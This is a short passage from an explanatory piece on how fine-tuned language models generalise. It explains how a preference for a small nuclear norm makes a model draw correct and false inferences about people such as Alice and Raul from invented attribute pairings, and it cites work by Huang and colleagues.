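False inferences have the same source as some correct ones. If the two columns in the earlier example of Alice and Raul were "plays tennis" and "likes jazz", the calculation would be the same, so a preference for a small nuclear norm would lead the model to infer from Raul playing tennis that he likes jazz. The models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on invented pairings tended to make this kind of mistake. In their theory, training a single combined matrix would remove the tendency, but it would also stop the model from inferring that Raul speaks French.
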